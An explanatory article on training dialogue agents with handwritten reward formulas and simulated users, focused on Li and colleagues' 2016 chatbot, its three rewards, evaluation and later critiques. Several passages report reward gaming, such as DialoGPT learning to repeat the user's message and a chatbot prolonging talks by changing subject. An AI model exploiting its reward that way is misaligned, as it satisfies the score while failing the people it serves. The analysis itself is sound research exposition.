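# Dialogue agents trained with handcrafted rewards and user simulators

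## How a dialogue agent learns from a reward

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds conversations with people, in text or speech. Early dialogue agents followed scripts. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT, matched the user's words against stored patterns and used the matches to build its answers. From the late 1990s, researchers tried reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earn higher rewards. In much of this research, the developers wrote the formula that calculated the reward, known as a handcrafted reward, and had the agent talk to a user simulator, a program that plays the user.

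The method serves two kinds of agent. A task-oriented agent helps the user reach a goal, such as finding a restaurant or booking cinema tickets. An open-domain agent, or chatbot, converses on any subject with no task to finish. In their survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, Gao, Galley and Li (2018) point out that the number of turns in a conversation affects the two agents' rewards in opposite ways. More turns lower a task-oriented agent's reward, because it should finish quickly, and raise a chatbot's, because it should keep the user talking.

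### A conversation as a series of decisions

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers describe a dialogue as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, credit Levin and colleagues with doing this first, in 1997. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) describes any dialogue system as a set of states, a set of actions and a strategy for choosing actions.

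The state is the agent's record of the conversation so far, and the action is what the agent does next. The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action given the state, often by giving each possible action a probability and sampling one accordingly. After the user replies, the agent updates the state and receives a reward, and the cycle repeats until the dialogue ends. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything that matters from earlier turns.

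States and actions vary widely between systems. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a cinema booking system whose state marks the film, the day and the screening time as unknown, known or confirmed, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. Listing every actual film and date instead would make the number unmanageable. The actions are abstract acts such as "ask for the day" or "confirm the film", and a separate component turns the chosen act into a sentence. For a chatbot, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) defines the state as the text of the last two turns and the action as the reply itself, which can be any sentence of any length.

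The agent's aim is the highest average total reward over a whole conversation,

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first action and so on, and γ, a number no greater than 1, lets the developer count later rewards for less. Gao and colleagues sketch a typical scheme for a task-oriented agent: +20 at the end if the user got what they wanted, −20 if not, and −1 for every turn along the way. With γ set to 1, a successful booking with eight turns of penalty totals 12, the same booking with fifteen totals 5, and a failure after eight turns totals −28. Nearly all the information comes at the end. The agent learns that a conversation went wrong but not which of the eight turns spoiled it, a difficulty that reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment.

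### One learning step, with numbers

Some algorithms estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring and then choose the best. Another family, policy gradient, skips the estimate and adjusts the policy directly. The agent draws a reply from its policy, observes the reward, and changes the network's parameters so that the same reply becomes more or less probable next time:

change = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log p(reply)

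The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make that reply more probable. The baseline is a reference level for the reward.

Suppose a user types "How old are you?" and the policy has only two replies, "I don't know" and "Thirty. And you?", with scores of 1.39 and 0. The softmax rule converts these scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, which gives 0.80 and 0.20. Suppose also that the reward is 1 for the first reply and 3 for the second, and that the step size is 0.5. The gradient raises the drawn reply's score by one minus its probability and lowers the other score by the same amount.

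Without a baseline, drawing the worse reply, "I don't know", makes it more likely, because its reward is low but still positive. The agent draws this reply four times in five. Each time, the reply's score rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the other reply's score falls by 0.1, which raises the probability of "I don't know" from 0.80 to 0.83. One time in five, the agent draws the better reply. Its score then rises by 0.5 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.2 and the other falls by 1.2, which raises the better reply's probability from 0.20 to 0.73 in one step.

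Subtracting a baseline equal to the policy's current average reward, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, changes the reward for "I don't know" from 1 to −0.4 and the reward for "Thirty. And you?" from 3 to 1.6.

| Reply drawn | Probability before | Reward | Probability after, no baseline | Probability after, baseline 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.80 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| "Thirty. And you?" | 0.20 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

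With the baseline, both draws move the scores in the right direction, and the large jump shrinks. The gap between the two scores still closes by 0.32 per step on average, the same as without the baseline. Subtracting a constant reduces noise without changing the average update because the probabilities sum to one, so its effects through the two replies cancel out on average. Li and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict a suitable baseline for their chatbot.

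The 2016 chatbot's training update weights each reply by the sum of rewards over the whole simulated dialogue, so a clumsy reply in an otherwise good conversation becomes more likely along with the rest. The method needs many conversations for these errors to cancel out.

### Where "I don't know" comes from

Policy gradient can only reinforce replies that the policy already sometimes produces, and a network with random parameters produces gibberish. Chatbot developers therefore started with a model that could already write sentences, usually a sequence-to-sequence model, which links two neural networks. The encoder reads the previous turn word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers. The decoder uses those numbers to write a reply one word at a time, with each word depending on the ones before it. Training adjusts the model to make each reply in a set of recorded exchanges as probable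 as possible, given the turn before it.

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained one such model on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The subtitle files do not mark who is speaking, so they treated each line as the answer to the line before. The model's answers could be surprisingly good. Told "my name is david" and asked for the name, it answered "david". But it answered "i'm a lawyer" when asked for its job and "i'm a doctor" when asked what it did. Vinyals and Le acknowledged that the training objective was the wrong one, since people talk to exchange information over many turns and the model learns only to predict the next line.

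The best-known symptom is dull replies. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) lists the replies that a model trained on subtitles ranked highest. For "How old are you?", the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 (closer to zero is more probable). "I'm fine" scored −1.06, and "Twenty-five" only −1.64.

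Frequency is part of the cause, since 0.45 per cent of the sentences in that training set contained "I don't know", which is a lot for a single phrase. The rest of the cause is that more informative replies split their probability among many wordings. Suppose that, of a hundred recorded answers to the age question, ten are "I don't know" and ninety are real ages, worded so variously that no single wording occurs more than three times. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives 10 per cent to "I don't know" and at most 3 per cent to any real answer. Its most probable reply is therefore "I don't know", although nine people in ten gave their age. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) notes that dull responses are all dull in a similar way, whereas interesting ones differ from one another. "I don't know" has this advantage with almost any question because it is nearly always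 a possible answer.

Li and colleagues proposed ranking replies by mutual information, roughly how closely the reply and the user's message are related. One version subtracts a share of the reply's overall probability, so that sentences likely after any message rank lower. Another adds the probability of recovering the user's message from the reply, which is low for "I don't know" because so many messages could have led to it. On Twitter conversations, the second version raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to total words from 0.107 to 0.270. It only re-ranks candidates generated by the old model, and Gao and colleagues judge that it reduces blandness without removing it because most of those candidates are already bland. It also scores one reply at a time, so it doesn't penalize a reply that is fine in itself but leaves the other person with nothing to answer. A reward over whole conversations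 was meant to address this.

### Why the reward was a formula and the user a program

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply or each conversation, and no dependable automatic score existed. The usual measure was BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, which counts the word sequences that a machine's sentence shares with a human's. Good translations of the same sentence tend to resemble each other, but a good reply may share no words with the recorded one. In their survey, Gao and colleagues cite figures showing that the rank correlation between such measures and human judgment was about 0.1 for single replies and rose to nearly 0.5 only over sets of a hundred. Such measures may be adequate for comparing two finished systems, but they are close to useless for teaching an agent which sentences to repeat. People can judge single conversations, but Gao and colleagues describe asking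 them for ratings as "intrusive and costly".

Developers based rewards on what they thought made a good conversation. For chatbots, they wrote formulas for qualities such as being easy to answer and not repeating oneself. For task-oriented agents, task success was a firmer criterion, but the weights were still a matter of judgment. Under the scheme of +20 for success, −20 for failure and −1 per turn, giving up now scores −20, while continuing for n more turns with a probability p of success scores 40p − 20 − n on average. Continuing is therefore better whenever 40p is greater than n, so an agent trained on this reward will put a user through nine more turns for a one-in-four chance of getting a ticket. The developer who set the weights made that trade-off for users, who might not agree with it.

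Researchers turned to simulated users because training an agent takes so many dialogues. Gao and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive to train with thousands or tens of thousands of turns from real users, and Kwan and colleagues add that a badly trained early policy puts off the users it needs to learn from. Recorded dialogues are too few to replace real users. Schatzmann and colleagues estimated that even trivial systems easily exceed 100,000 combinations of state and action, while collections held around a thousand annotated dialogues. Worse, a recording contains only what the old system did, so an agent cannot use it to find out what would have happened after a different question. A simulator can answer any question as often as necessary. It also makes success easy to check, because the developer's software generates the simulated user's goal, whereas only a real caller knows their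 own goal.

Each of these substitutions carries the risk that the formula leaves out something that matters, and an agent that maximises the formula will then exploit the omission. *DialoGPT* (2019), which describes a Microsoft chatbot model, reports this problem with the mutual-information idea. The model was trained by policy gradient, with the probability of recovering the user's message from the reply as its reward. The reward rose steadily because the model learned to repeat the user's message, which made the message easy to recover. The same score had been useful for re-ranking sensible candidates, because none of them was likely to be a copy, but training could move the model towards any sentence.

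The simulated user may not behave like a real one. Schatzmann and colleagues ask for a simulator that responds as a real user might in the same situation, varies as much as real users do, stays consistent within a conversation, and is simple enough to fit to a small set of recordings. These requirements conflict. Suppose a simulator always states its travel date clearly and never changes it. Confirming the date then takes an extra turn with no benefit, so the agent learns not to confirm, and it can book the wrong day for a real caller on a bad line. The agent has overfitted to the simulator, meaning it has learned behaviour that works only because of the simulator's peculiarities. Gao and colleagues report that such policies often fail with a different simulator or with people, and they regard the gap between simulated and real users as the main limitation of the approach. There is no agreed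 way to measure that gap in advance. Developers can test the agent on a second simulator, which is cheap but may share the first one's faults, or on people, which brings back the expense they were trying to avoid.

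## The 2016 chatbot with three handwritten rewards

Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford, Alan Ritter of Ohio State University, and Michel Galley and Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft Research tried rewarding an open-domain chatbot over whole conversations. They presented the work in November 2016 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Gao and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the paper, call it the first attempt to apply reinforcement learning to a chatbot that uses only a neural network to turn messages into replies.

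The researchers had let two agents talk to each other, both running the 2015 method that ranks replies by mutual information. In one conversation, one agent asked the other where it was going, and the other said it was going to the restroom. The first said "See you later", and the two then kept repeating "See you later" to each other. Another conversation opened with "How old are you?" One agent answered "I'm 16", the other said "16?", and from there they only told each other that they didn't know what they were talking about.

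People can disagree about where that second conversation went wrong. Li and colleagues point to "I'm 16", which is informative and coherent but gives the other speaker nothing to continue from. For comparison, they cite the "yes, and" rule of improvised comedy, under which a performer accepts what a partner offers and adds to it. When Li retold the dialogue in his dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse*, he instead blamed the first "I don't know what you are talking about", which comes later. The 2016 system doesn't need anyone to label the bad line. Its developers wrote formulas that score each reply, added up the scores over a simulated conversation, and trained the policy on the sum.

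### Three formulas

The reward called ease of answering, r₁, rests on a list of eight dull replies that the researchers compiled by hand, among them "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about". A reply earns more if these are unlikely answers to it:

r₁ = − average over the eight dull replies s of [log p(s | a) ÷ number of words in s]

Here a is the reply being scored, and p(s | a) is the probability that an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model, trained only on recorded dialogue, would answer a with s. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the minus sign makes r₁ positive. Dividing by length stops long phrases from dominating. For example, if the model gives every word a probability of one half, the four words of "I have no idea" have a negative log-probability of 2.77, and the eight words of "I don't know what you are talking about" have 5.55. Both come to 0.69 per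 word.

A developer who forbids the chatbot to say "I don't know" then has to block its variants one by one. Li (2016) illustrates this in *Neural Dialogue Generation*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, with the same words followed by two full stops, then by three exclamation marks, then "I haven't the faintest idea", then "How should I know?". With r₁, the researchers expected the model to represent dull sentences in similar ways, so that a reply that makes the eight listed phrases unlikely would make their paraphrases unlikely too.

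The model that supplies these probabilities is separate from the policy in training. If the policy scored itself, it could raise r₁ by becoming less likely to say "I don't know", without making its replies any easier to answer. With a separate model, though, r₁ reflects which replies a model of film subtitles would have trouble answering, and people might have trouble with quite different ones.

Information flow, r₂, is there to discourage an agent from repeating itself:

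r₂ = − log cos(h₁, h₂)

The encoder condenses the agent's previous turn into a list of numbers, h₁, and its new turn into another, h₂. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the agent repeats itself exactly, the cosine is 1 and r₂ is 0. A cosine of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 2.30. Repetition therefore earns no bonus, although the researchers describe r₂ as a penalty on similarity. The comparison covers only the agent's own turns, so r₂ doesn't penalize an agent for echoing its partner, as in "16?".

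Both r₁ and r₂ could reward nonsense. Gao and colleagues explain that together they favour a chatbot that keeps bringing in new information and changes the subject so often that users lose track. Semantic coherence, r₃, is the counterweight:

r₃ = log p(a | previous two turns) ÷ words in a + log p_back(q | a) ÷ words in q

The first part is the ordinary model's log-probability for the reply, given the conversation so far. In the second part, q is the partner's last turn, and p_back comes from a model trained in reverse to predict q from the reply. Neither part can be positive, so r₃ is at most zero.

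Li had considered other measures. The lecture slides list an informativeness score based on tf-idf, which gives more weight to words that are rare in a collection, a count of the turns before the conversation produces a dull reply, and mutual information, which carried over most directly into the paper. The turn count is closer to what the researchers wanted than r₁ is, but it is only available after the conversation is over. The published r₁ depends only on the next turn and can be computed without simulation.

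### Mutual information as a goal for dialogue

The coherence reward goes back to the 2015 paper by Li and colleagues, who borrowed mutual information from speech recognition, where researchers had used it since the 1980s. For a message S and a reply T, it is

log [p(S, T) ÷ (p(S) × p(T))] = log p(T | S) − log p(T)

The right-hand side compares the reply's probability after this message with its probability in general. In the invented answers to the age question, "I don't know" had a probability of 10 per cent and no real age had more than 3 per cent. Suppose that "I don't know" makes up 2 per cent of all replies in the collection and "Twenty-five" makes up 0.1 per cent. After the question, "I don't know" is five times as likely as usual, which scores log 5 = 1.61. "Twenty-five", at 3 per cent, is thirty times as likely as usual, so it gets the higher score of log 30 = 3.40.

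Another version of the score subtracts only a fraction λ of the second term, giving log p(T | S) − λ log p(T). When λ is 0, "I don't know" again scores highest. With the numbers above, "Twenty-five" scores higher once λ exceeds 0.4.

Subtracting log p(T) penalises any sentence that is probable in general, whether because it is a stock phrase or because it is correct English, so the method tended to pick ungrammatical replies. The researchers limited the penalty to the first few words, reasoning that the opening of a sentence largely determines the rest and that the bad grammar mostly appeared towards the end.

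The other version avoids the problem by algebra. Bayes' rule says that log p(T) equals log p(T | S) + log p(S) − log p(S | T). Putting that into the formula, and dropping log p(S) because it is the same for every candidate reply, gives

(1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T)

This version adds the probability of recovering the message from the reply and does not penalize common replies. The researchers computed that probability with a second network, trained on the same exchanges with message and reply swapped. If λ is one half, the expression is half the sum of the forward and backward log-probabilities, which is the form of r₃. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the corresponding text, as r₃ does, makes the expression an approximation to mutual information.

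Four stock replies, including "Oh my god" and "I don't think that is a good idea", made up 32 per cent of the ordinary subtitle model's replies. On test messages from film scripts, the version that subtracts log p(T) raised the ratio of distinct words to total words from 0.0056 to 0.0184. For example, given "How much time do you have here?", the ordinary model replied "I don't know" and the new one replied "Not long enough. Sorry, sir."

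The researchers had paid judges compare the backward version with the ordinary model on 1,000 Twitter messages. The judges preferred the backward version by a mean difference of 0.11, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.14. The researchers had told the judges to prefer specific replies to generic ones, so the result mainly confirms that the objective worked as designed. In a separate round, judges gave the new system an average of 3.84 on a five-point scale for overall quality, but they rated no other system.

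### Adding the rewards up

The 2016 chatbot's reward for a reply is a weighted sum in which coherence counts as much as the other two terms together:

reward = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

Suppose an agent has said "I'm going home now" and its partner has asked "So early?" Here are three possible replies with invented scores. Reply A is "Yes, I'm going home." Reply B is "I've got an exam tomorrow. Could you test me tonight?" Reply C is "Happy birthday, Captain!"

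| Reply | r₁ | Cosine with own last turn | r₂ | r₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repetitive | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.11 | −2.5 | −0.92 |
| B, engaging | 3.2 | 0.3 | 1.20 | −3.7 | −0.75 |
| C, off topic | 5.0 | 0.01 | 4.61 | −6.0 | −0.60 |

B beats A, as the designers would want. It is less predictable than A and scores 0.60 lower on coherence, but it scores 0.50 higher on ease of answering and 0.27 higher on information flow, the reward for saying something new. C beats both, even though its birthday wishes have nothing to do with going home. Birthday wishes call for thanks, so dull answers are unlikely after them. C scores 1.15 lower than B on coherence, but 0.45 higher on ease of answering and 0.85 higher on information flow.

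Giving coherence more weight would fix this only within a narrow range. If r₁ and r₂ share the remaining weight equally, C wins for any coherence weight below about 0.53 and A wins for any weight above about 0.56, so the reply a person would choose wins only between those values. Different invented scores would widen or narrow this range, but one set of weights would still have to work for every reply the chatbot might produce.

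Much of C's advantage comes from r₂ having no upper limit. Each time the cosine falls to a tenth of its previous value, r₂ rises by 2.30 and the total by 0.58, whether or not a reader would find the two turns any less alike. To cancel that gain, r₃ would have to fall by 1.15. The logarithm is undefined at a cosine of zero and has no real value for negative cosines, which can occur. A working program therefore needs a floor under the cosine, which sets the largest possible bonus. A floor of 0.01 caps r₂ at 4.61, and a floor of 0.0001 caps it at 9.21. Since policy gradient multiplies each update by the reward, a few replies with near-zero cosines could dominate a stretch of training.

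In their survey, Gao and colleagues instead write r₂ as −log sigmoid(cos). The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so this r₂ always has a value and stays between 0.31 and 1.31. They also compare each turn with the partner's turn just before it. With the same three cosines, the totals become −0.86 for A, −0.91 for B and −1.58 for C. The birthday greeting drops to last place, but the repetitive reply now narrowly beats the engaging one, because this r₂ can change the total by at most 0.25.

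Li and colleagues saw their chatbot sometimes start a less relevant topic, and they traced this to the trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition in the reward weights.

### From film subtitles to simulated conversation

The researchers first trained a sequence-to-sequence model to imitate dialogue, using roughly 80 million examples from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles. In each example, the model received two consecutive lines and learned to predict the next one as the reply. The model had an attention mechanism, which lets the decoder use individual words of the input as it generates the reply.

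The chatbot was trained with policy gradient because it started from an imitation-trained network, whose parameters policy gradient could use unchanged. Those parameters would have been a poor starting point for Q-learning, a common alternative, because Q-learning estimates future rewards, which can differ by orders of magnitude from the log-probabilities that such a network produces.

The imitation model still said "I don't know" too often to learn much from conversation, because nearly all its samples would have been dull. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it for mutual information first. In 2015 they had used mutual information only to re-rank finished replies, but now they made it the reward for a small reinforcement learning problem with one turn per episode. The model sampled several replies to a pair of subtitle lines, the forward and backward models scored each complete reply,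 and policy gradient raised or lowered that reply's probability. They had needed re-ranking because the backward probability cannot be computed until a reply is finished, but policy gradient can learn from a score given only at the end.

For this stage, the September 2016 text of the paper gives a fixed baseline of −3, roughly the average score, whereas *Teaching Machines to Converse* describes a predicted baseline. The invented reply A, at −2.5, therefore has a multiplier of +0.5 and becomes more likely, while reply B, at −3.7, has a multiplier of −0.7 and becomes less likely. Training on mutual information alone would thus favor A, the repetitive reply, over B. It would also make reply C much less likely, with a multiplier of −3.

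Rewarding whole sentences from the start can badly damage a language model, because its early samples may be poor throughout. The researchers therefore phased the reward in, starting with the ends of sentences. For a reply of T words, they trained the first L words by ordinary imitation and the remaining T − L by reward, and gradually reduced L to zero.

The fine-tuned model became the starting policy for the stage that uses all three rewards. In this stage, two agents take turns. The first replies to an opening message from the subtitles, the second reads both the message and the reply and writes its own, and so on. Gao and colleagues describe the second agent as a user simulator built from a standard sequence-to-sequence model. No person takes part, and the simulated user's way of talking comes from film dialogue.

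An opening message such as "why?" gives the agents nothing to discuss, so Li and colleagues filtered a pool of 10 million subtitle messages, keeping the 0.8 million least likely to make the model reply "I don't know what you are talking about". This criterion is close to r₁, but applied to openings instead of replies. The filtering made the simulations more productive, but it also meant that the agent practised on the 8 per cent of openings that were easiest to answer, while people who use a chatbot may well open with "why?".

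At each step the researchers generated five candidate replies. An ordinary search for the five most probable sentences returns near-duplicates that differ in punctuation or a word ending, so they got more variety by sampling from the policy and adding random noise. If every candidate gets five answers, two turns make 25 possible conversations and five turns make 3,125. The researchers therefore began with two-turn conversations and gradually lengthened them to a maximum of five turns.

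Because the update uses the total reward over a simulated dialogue, the chatbot can learn how a reply affects later turns, which it could not learn from single replies. Suppose that "I'm 16" scores −0.80 and leads to two weaker turns at −0.95 and −1.10, a total of −2.85. Suppose "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" scores −0.90 and leads to turns at −0.75 and −0.80, a total of −2.45. The second reply has the higher total even though it scores lower at first, and the trained chatbot did tend to end its replies with questions.

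With scores like these, every extra turn lowers the total, so an agent that could end the conversation would gain by ending it immediately. The simulated agents could not do this because the curriculum fixed the number of turns. The five-turn limit also meant that a reply was not penalized for anything after the fifth turn, even a loop that began on the sixth.

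## What the 2016 chatbot learned to say

Li and colleagues first measured how long two copies of the trained chatbot could keep talking, using 1,000 opening messages to start simulated dialogues. They counted the turns until an agent used one of eight dull phrases or until two successive turns by the same agent shared more than 80 per cent of their words. They also cut off every dialogue before its eighth turn to reduce the risk of circular conversations. The plain sequence-to-sequence model averaged 2.68 turns, the mutual-information model 3.40 and the chatbot trained on all three rewards 4.48. The chatbot's training started from the mutual-information model, so the three rewards account for 1.08 of the 1.80 turns it gained over the plain model.

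The researchers also measured how varied the replies were by dividing the number of distinct words, and of distinct word pairs, by the total number of each. In a footnote, they reported BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the recorded reply, for 2,500 exchanges.

| Model | Turns | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 1.17 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 1.44 |
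| Three rewards | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 1.28 |

The new chatbot scored lower on BLEU than the mutual-information model. Li and colleagues had expected this, because the chatbot gets no reward for guessing the film character's next line. All three models scored near the bottom of BLEU's 0-to-100 scale.

The length result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rules that end a dialogue are nearly the same as the rewards. The test stops at a dull phrase, which r₁ discourages, or when an agent's successive turns overlap, which r₂ discourages. Longer dialogues therefore show that training produced the rewarded behaviour, but they are little evidence of improvement in anything the rewards leave out. The test also recognises dull replies by matching a list of phrases, so a dull reply that isn't on the list, such as "How should I know?", would probably have let the dialogue continue.

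### What the judges compared

Li and colleagues then paid crowd workers to choose between the new chatbot and the mutual-information model. Three judges saw each item and could call a tie.

| Question | Items | New chatbot | Mutual information | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better? | 500 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which single reply is easier to answer? | 500 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
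| Which five-turn dialogue is better? | 200 | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Single replies hardly improved. If each of the 500 items counts once, there were 200 wins and 180 losses, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

The second question restates r₁ in plain words, so a win there was also to be expected. It is still a better check than dialogue length, because people, not a subtitle model, judged what was hard to answer, and their judgments mostly matched r₁.

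The five-turn dialogues produced the widest margin, but they are also the hardest result to interpret. Five turns was the longest conversation the new chatbot had practised. Two mutual-information agents lasted 3.40 turns on average before one of them turned dull or repetitive, so many of their five-turn dialogues must have gone wrong before the end. The judges may have been rewarding the new chatbot for not saying "See you later" four times. They were also reading transcripts of two machines. Nobody in the study talked to the chatbot, so it never had to deal with a person who lost patience or asked the same thing twice. Li and colleagues tested the three rewards only in combination, so we can't tell which one caused the improvement.

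### The habits it picked up

The paper lists nine messages with each model's reply. Four of the new chatbot's replies end in a question, compared with one of the mutual-information model's. Li and colleagues described this habit as handing the conversation over to the user. Sometimes it works well, as when the chatbot answers "We'd have to talk to him" with "About what?" But when asked "What's your full name?", it replied "What's yours?", which is easy to answer but gives the other person no information. It replied to "I don't want to go home tonight" with "Why?", which the researchers had given as an example of a bad opening message.

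The dialogue that began with "How old are you?" and "I'm 16" went further with the new chatbot. The second agent added "Why are you asking?", the first said it had thought the other was 12, and the second asked what had made it think so. The first then said "I don't know what you are talking about", and the second replied that the first didn't know what it was saying. The new chatbot reached these last two sentences at the fifth turn, one turn later than the mutual-information agents.

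Another simulated dialogue never ended. One agent asks "What's your name?" and the other says "Daniel." The first asks "How old are you?" and the second answers "Twelve. What's your name?" The first then says that it is Daniel, the second asks how old it is, and the first answers "Twelve. What's your name?" The same exchange then repeats every three turns, with the roles swapped each time.

Because the loop has three lines and two speakers, each agent repeats a line only after saying the other two. The r₂ formula compares a turn with the agent's previous one, and those always differ, so an agent in the loop collects the bonus for new information on every turn. The length test doesn't detect the loop either, because none of the three lines is a dull phrase and no two successive turns by one agent overlap. This dialogue would therefore run to the cut-off and count as one of the longest in the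 sample.

Li and colleagues attributed the repetition to the chatbot reading only the last two turns before it replies. When "Daniel" and "How old are you?" come up together again, the chatbot has the same input as before, so if it always picks its most probable reply, it will keep giving the same answer. Both agents run the same network, so swapping their roles doesn't help.

After seeing these loops and the sudden changes of subject, the researchers concluded that a handwritten reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation" and that the system would ideally get its rewards from people.

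### When people talked to a copy

Two years later, Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), a group at Microsoft and Beihang University, ran the missing test on a rebuilt version. For *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, they completed a public implementation of the 2016 method and trained it on Chinese forum conversations. Their list of dull replies was different (it included "Are you a man or a woman?"), so the results are better evidence about the method than about the original chatbot. Three annotators rated 14.2 per cent of the rebuilt chatbot's replies as informative and interesting, compared with 4.4 per cent for a plain sequence-to-sequence model and 18.0 per cent for a rival model trained purely by imitation.

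Five testers then each held 100 conversations with every chatbot, without knowing which one they were talking to. A conversation ended when the tester saw no way to continue or when the chatbot repeated itself. The rebuilt system averaged 4.54 turns with people and 4.36 with a copy of itself. Its simulated dialogues soon became repetitive, with both agents saying that they came from Shanghai too.

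Xu and colleagues were presenting their own chatbot, which is a useful comparison because they rewarded conversation length directly. Two thirds of the reward was the expected number of turns still to come, and one third was relevance, scored by a separate network. They froze the part of the system that writes sentences, to keep its language from drifting away from human language. They trained only the part that chooses the type of the next turn, such as a question on the current subject or a statement on a new one.

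The chatbot learned to prolong conversations by changing the subject. The share of its simulated dialogues that contained a change of subject rose from 65.4 per cent before reinforcement learning to 94.4 per cent afterwards, compared with 78.2 per cent in a sample of real forum dialogues. The share of replies that annotators rated as senseless or irrelevant rose from 27.9 to 34.1 per cent, and the share they rated as informative and interesting rose from 24.4 to 27.3 per cent.

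This chatbot's conversations lasted 3.51 turns longer than the rebuilt 2016 system's in simulation, and 1.04 turns longer with people. The researchers had again used the same stopping rules to compute the reward and to run the simulated test, while human testers could end a conversation themselves. The rules check for repetition within three successive turns, so they would also have missed the loop about Daniel.

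### Better formulas or none

Some critics thought the fault lay in how the method spreads a reward over a reply. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) object that the method applies a score earned over several turns to each word, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. If "I don't know" is a bad answer to a question about someone's name, the method penalizes "I" as much as "know", even though a good answer, "I am John", also begins with "I". Their own method uses the reward to adjust not only the word choices but also a set of numbers that the network draws once per reply, before it writes any words.

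Li gave up the handwritten formulas within months. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to tell human dialogue from machine dialogue, and rewarded the chatbot according to how human that network rated its replies. Judges preferred this chatbot's single replies to the mutual-information model's by 62 per cent to 18, compared with 40 to 36 for the 2016 chatbot. On conversations the score was 72 to 10, almost the same as the earlier 72 to 12, though the new dialogues had three turns instead of five. The learned reward seems to have helped mainly with single replies, where the handwritten one had made little difference.

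Training broke down after a few hours unless the researchers also kept giving the chatbot human replies. Without them, a chatbot that had got worse learned only that its sentences were bad and never saw a good one. The researchers also kept some handwritten rules outside the reward. They dropped very short replies from the training data and penalised the chatbot for reusing a word while writing a reply.

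*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) is more pessimistic, arguing that nobody can define a meaningful reward for social conversation. It cites XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers maximised the number of turns per session, and doubts that the resulting behaviour would impress a human. The subject-changing chatbot gives that doubt some support. But the argument depends on the conversation having no purpose that anyone could check, and many conversations have one.

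In *Learning as Conversation*, Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to teach the user the content of a short passage. The teacher chatbot can read the passage, but the simulated student it practises with cannot. The teacher's reward has two parts. Coverage is a formula for how much a new reply increases the word overlap between the conversation and the passage. Coherence comes from a network trained to tell the real next reply in a recorded dialogue from later ones. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also continued training the teacher on human dialogues to keep it fluent.

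Unlike the 2016 study, this one tested each reward alone. When a user asked "What is the plane famous for?" about a passage on Concorde, the chatbot trained only on coverage copied a sentence giving the dates when the plane first flew and entered service. The one trained only on coherence answered the question incorrectly, saying that Concorde "is famous for the speed of sound at Mach 2.04." The one trained on both said that it was famous for a maximum speed over twice the speed of sound.

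Twenty-four people chatted with the different versions and rated them from 0 to 3. The version with both rewards scored highest on encyclopaedia passages (2.37), news (2.53) and research abstracts (2.09), while the chatbot without reinforcement learning scored 1.84, 1.87 and 1.40. The ratings also show that a reward can mislead when it is also used as a measure. On news, the coherence network scored the coherence-only chatbot above the mixed one (0.845 against 0.604), but people rated the mixed one higher for coherence (2.57 against 2.40 out of 3). The two rankings also differed on the abstracts and matched only on the encyclopaedia passages.

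### Handwritten terms in 2025 and 2026

Today's language models rarely need a reward formula to make them interesting, and developers now write rules for narrower faults. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a small model that learns to reason through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. If a response contains repetitive patterns, the developers multiply the reward for its answer by 0.1.

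Developers still write rules of this kind for chatbots. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes models that play characters in games. After imitation training, the characters' replies grew longer as a conversation went on, sometimes broke the markup that separates actions from speech, and occasionally copied earlier lines word for word. The developers wrote three tests to correct this. The reply must follow the markup rules, its spoken part must have between 1 and 100 characters, and no sentence in it may be too similar to any sentence the character has said before. The reward is 1 if the reply passes all three tests and 0 otherwise.

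In the 2016 chatbot, a large enough bonus for novelty could make up for an irrelevant reply. Taking the minimum removes this trade-off, but none of the three tests measures relevance. An agent that says "Happy birthday, Captain!" to someone who is going home would get full marks, and the developers depend on the imitation-trained model not to say it.
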